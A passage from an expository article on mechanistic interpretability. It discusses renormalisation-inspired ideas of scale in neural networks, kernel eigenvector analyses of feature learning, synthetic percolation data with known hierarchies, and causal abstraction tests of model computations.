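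Removing detail can also create long-range connections. In a two-dimensional Ising model, removing spins in a regular pattern gives an exact description in which distant spins interact directly. Physicists can drop these interactions to keep the description simple, but then it is no longer exact.

Different measures of scale in a network, such as depth and span of text, can also give different results. A text's topic spans the whole document but is already partly readable in the embeddings, so removing detail by depth could discard different information than removing it by span. Greenspan and colleagues think that if there is a single natural scale, it will probably be a combination of several. It is also unclear how to rescale what remains after each step, because networks have no physical units to guide the choice.

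### Small quantities that still matter

A quantity can fade under renormalisation and still determine the large-scale result. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant. For example, suppose a system settles at the positive value of $m$ that minimises

$$-m^2 + u\,m^4.$$

This value is $m = 1/\sqrt{2u}$, or about 7 for $u = 0.01$ and 71 for $u = 0.0001$. If we set $u$ to zero because it is so small, there is no minimum.

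A simpler version of the problem can occur in a network. Suppose an activation varies along two perpendicular directions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 100. Both then contribute equally to the output. A method that keeps only the direction with the most variance would discard the second, losing 0.01% of the activation's variance but half of the output's.

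If discarding fine detail damages the predictions, Greenspan and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- The scale doesn't follow the network's own hierarchy.
- The cutoff doesn't match the level of detail at which the features exist.
- The measure of relevance doesn't match what the computation needs.
- One of the discarded features is dangerously irrelevant.

These explanations are useful after a failure, but they also make the general proposal hard to refute, since a researcher can always try another scale or cutoff. Specific versions of the proposal are easier to test. The authors expect a rich analogy with physics rather than a strict correspondence, and warn that guarantees proved in ideal cases may weaken in real systems.

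### Using the network's gradients to define a scale

The way a network responds to training offers one possible measure of closeness. If $f(x)$ is the network's output and $w$ its weights, the empirical neural tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x_1,x_2) = \nabla_w f(x_1) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_2).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the kernel as a measure of how similarly the network's outputs for two examples change after a tiny update to the weights. If the kernel is large for two sentences, a small training step on one also changes the output for the other.

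For $N$ inputs, the kernel is an $N \times N$ matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern that assigns a number to every input, much as a latent does. In the simplest theory, the eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns that pattern. A researcher can keep the patterns whose eigenvalues exceed a cutoff, then lower the cutoff to add finer ones. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues suggests a natural cutoff.

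Greenspan and colleagues describe a calculation by Howard, Jefferson and others in which the data determine the cutoff. It concerns Gaussian processes, which describe certain infinitely wide networks and have a similar kernel. Training can't learn a pattern whose eigenvalue is far below the noise variance divided by the number of examples. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, this threshold is 0.001, so training mostly can't learn a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. With 100,000 examples, the threshold falls to 0.00001 and the pattern becomes learnable. The calculation removes the unlearnable patterns step by step and adjusts the noise to make up for them. This is renormalisation in a fairly full sense, but the kernel is fixed, so the network doesn't develop new features.

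In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tried the kernel on networks that do learn features. One was a small MLP trained to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29, a task whose solution researchers already understood. The first layer represents $a$ and $b$ separately as waves of different frequencies, and the second uses waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$.

The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. The first group matched the waves in $a$ and $b$, and the second matched those in $a+b$ and $a-b$. On a scale where 28 means perfect overlap, the first group scored 27.5 for the waves in $a$ and the second scored 26.5 for those in $a+b$. Random directions scored about 1.8.

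The two groups therefore correspond to two stages of a composition. However, the first group was already present before training, because it follows from the input format and the architecture. Only the second group's match to the sum waves developed during training, most rapidly around the time the network began to generalise to new pairs of numbers. The evidence that the network computes the second group from the first comes from the earlier analysis of the solution, not from the eigenvalues.

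In a one-layer transformer trained on the same task, the top eigenvectors also matched the waves the model used. But Lin had to analyse each set of weights separately, because the kernels at different layers differed in size by orders of magnitude and the largest would have hidden the rest. A method that covers all layers would have to rescale the kernels to make them comparable.

The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model with 18 layers, and 1,024 excerpts from children's stories. At each layer, Lin looked among the top 25 kernel directions for the best match to each of 14 grammatical features of the next word, and compared the results with those from the top 25 principal components of the activations. The score is the probability that a random example with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The kernel directions scored higher on 13 of the 14 features,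 including nouns (0.994, compared with 0.964 for principal components) and plurals (0.799, compared with 0.718). They scored slightly lower on third-person forms (0.841, compared with 0.859).

This is encouraging for such a small dataset, but principal components are a weak baseline. There was no comparison with an SAE, which would need more data to train. Lin also describes the results as correlational, because no experiment changed the model along these directions. Even with a causal test, a pattern that training can easily change isn't necessarily one that strongly affects the model's behaviour.

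### Data with known general and specific levels

The random hierarchy model provides a known hierarchy of parts and wholes. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) instead constructs data with a hierarchy of general and specific groups. Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when one fills the sites of a grid at random. At a critical density, clusters of all sizes form, and splitting one gives smaller clusters with the same statistical structure.

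The levels are built up from single points by joining neighbouring groups in random order. Each merger creates a new group with its own random value, and the two merged groups become its children. For each point, the network has to predict the sum of the values of all groups that contain it, including the point itself, divided by the square root of the number of those groups. If a point's own value is 0.3 and it belongs to two larger groups with values of −1.0 and 0.5, the target is $-0.2/\sqrt{3} \approx -0.12$.

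Three-block MLPs trained on a single cluster of 200,000 points explained 94% of the variance in the targets, and those trained on a larger dataset of many clusters explained 88%. Both did about as well as copying the value of the nearest known point. Linear probes could read the values of individual groups more accurately from the activations than from the raw inputs. This advantage was smaller for large groups, perhaps because they are already easy to distinguish by position.

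Accuracy hardly changed from block to block, and Brill and Carlson found no sign that the network adds up the hierarchy level by level. So a network can learn data with a real hierarchy without arranging the levels in order across its layers. One reason may be that the hierarchy is over 100 levels deep in places, too many for three blocks to give each level its own layer. Nearby points also share most of their groups, so the network could do well by learning which points are close together.

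Brill and Carlson say that interventions are needed to find out whether the network uses the values the probes read. They also suggest using the data to see whether SAEs show splitting and absorption, which would be a good test because the correct groups are known. The data leave out parts and wholes, and the current version has no text or classification tasks.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction offers another formal account of levels, one that doesn't require a notion of distance. It asks whether a simple description of a system predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed system. Let $\tau$ translate a detailed state into the simple description, let $i$ be an intervention on the detailed system, and let $j$ be the corresponding one in the simple description. The two descriptions agree if

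$$\tau(i(x)) = j(\tau(x)),$$

where $i(x)$ and $j(\tau(x))$ are the states that result after each system has run. In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

A simple description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas has two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. This description correctly predicts the model's answer after researchers replace its internal representation of Texas with that of California. A full test would cover many cities and states and include interventions on the other variables.

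This makes causal abstraction better suited than renormalisation to testing a proposed composition, because the test follows each step from cause to effect. But the researcher has to supply the simple description and say which parts of the network correspond to it. Greenspan and colleagues see renormalisation as a possible extension that would connect descriptions at several scales and bound the effect of what each one leaves out. For the Dallas question, such a bound would have to cover the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which the two-step description omits.
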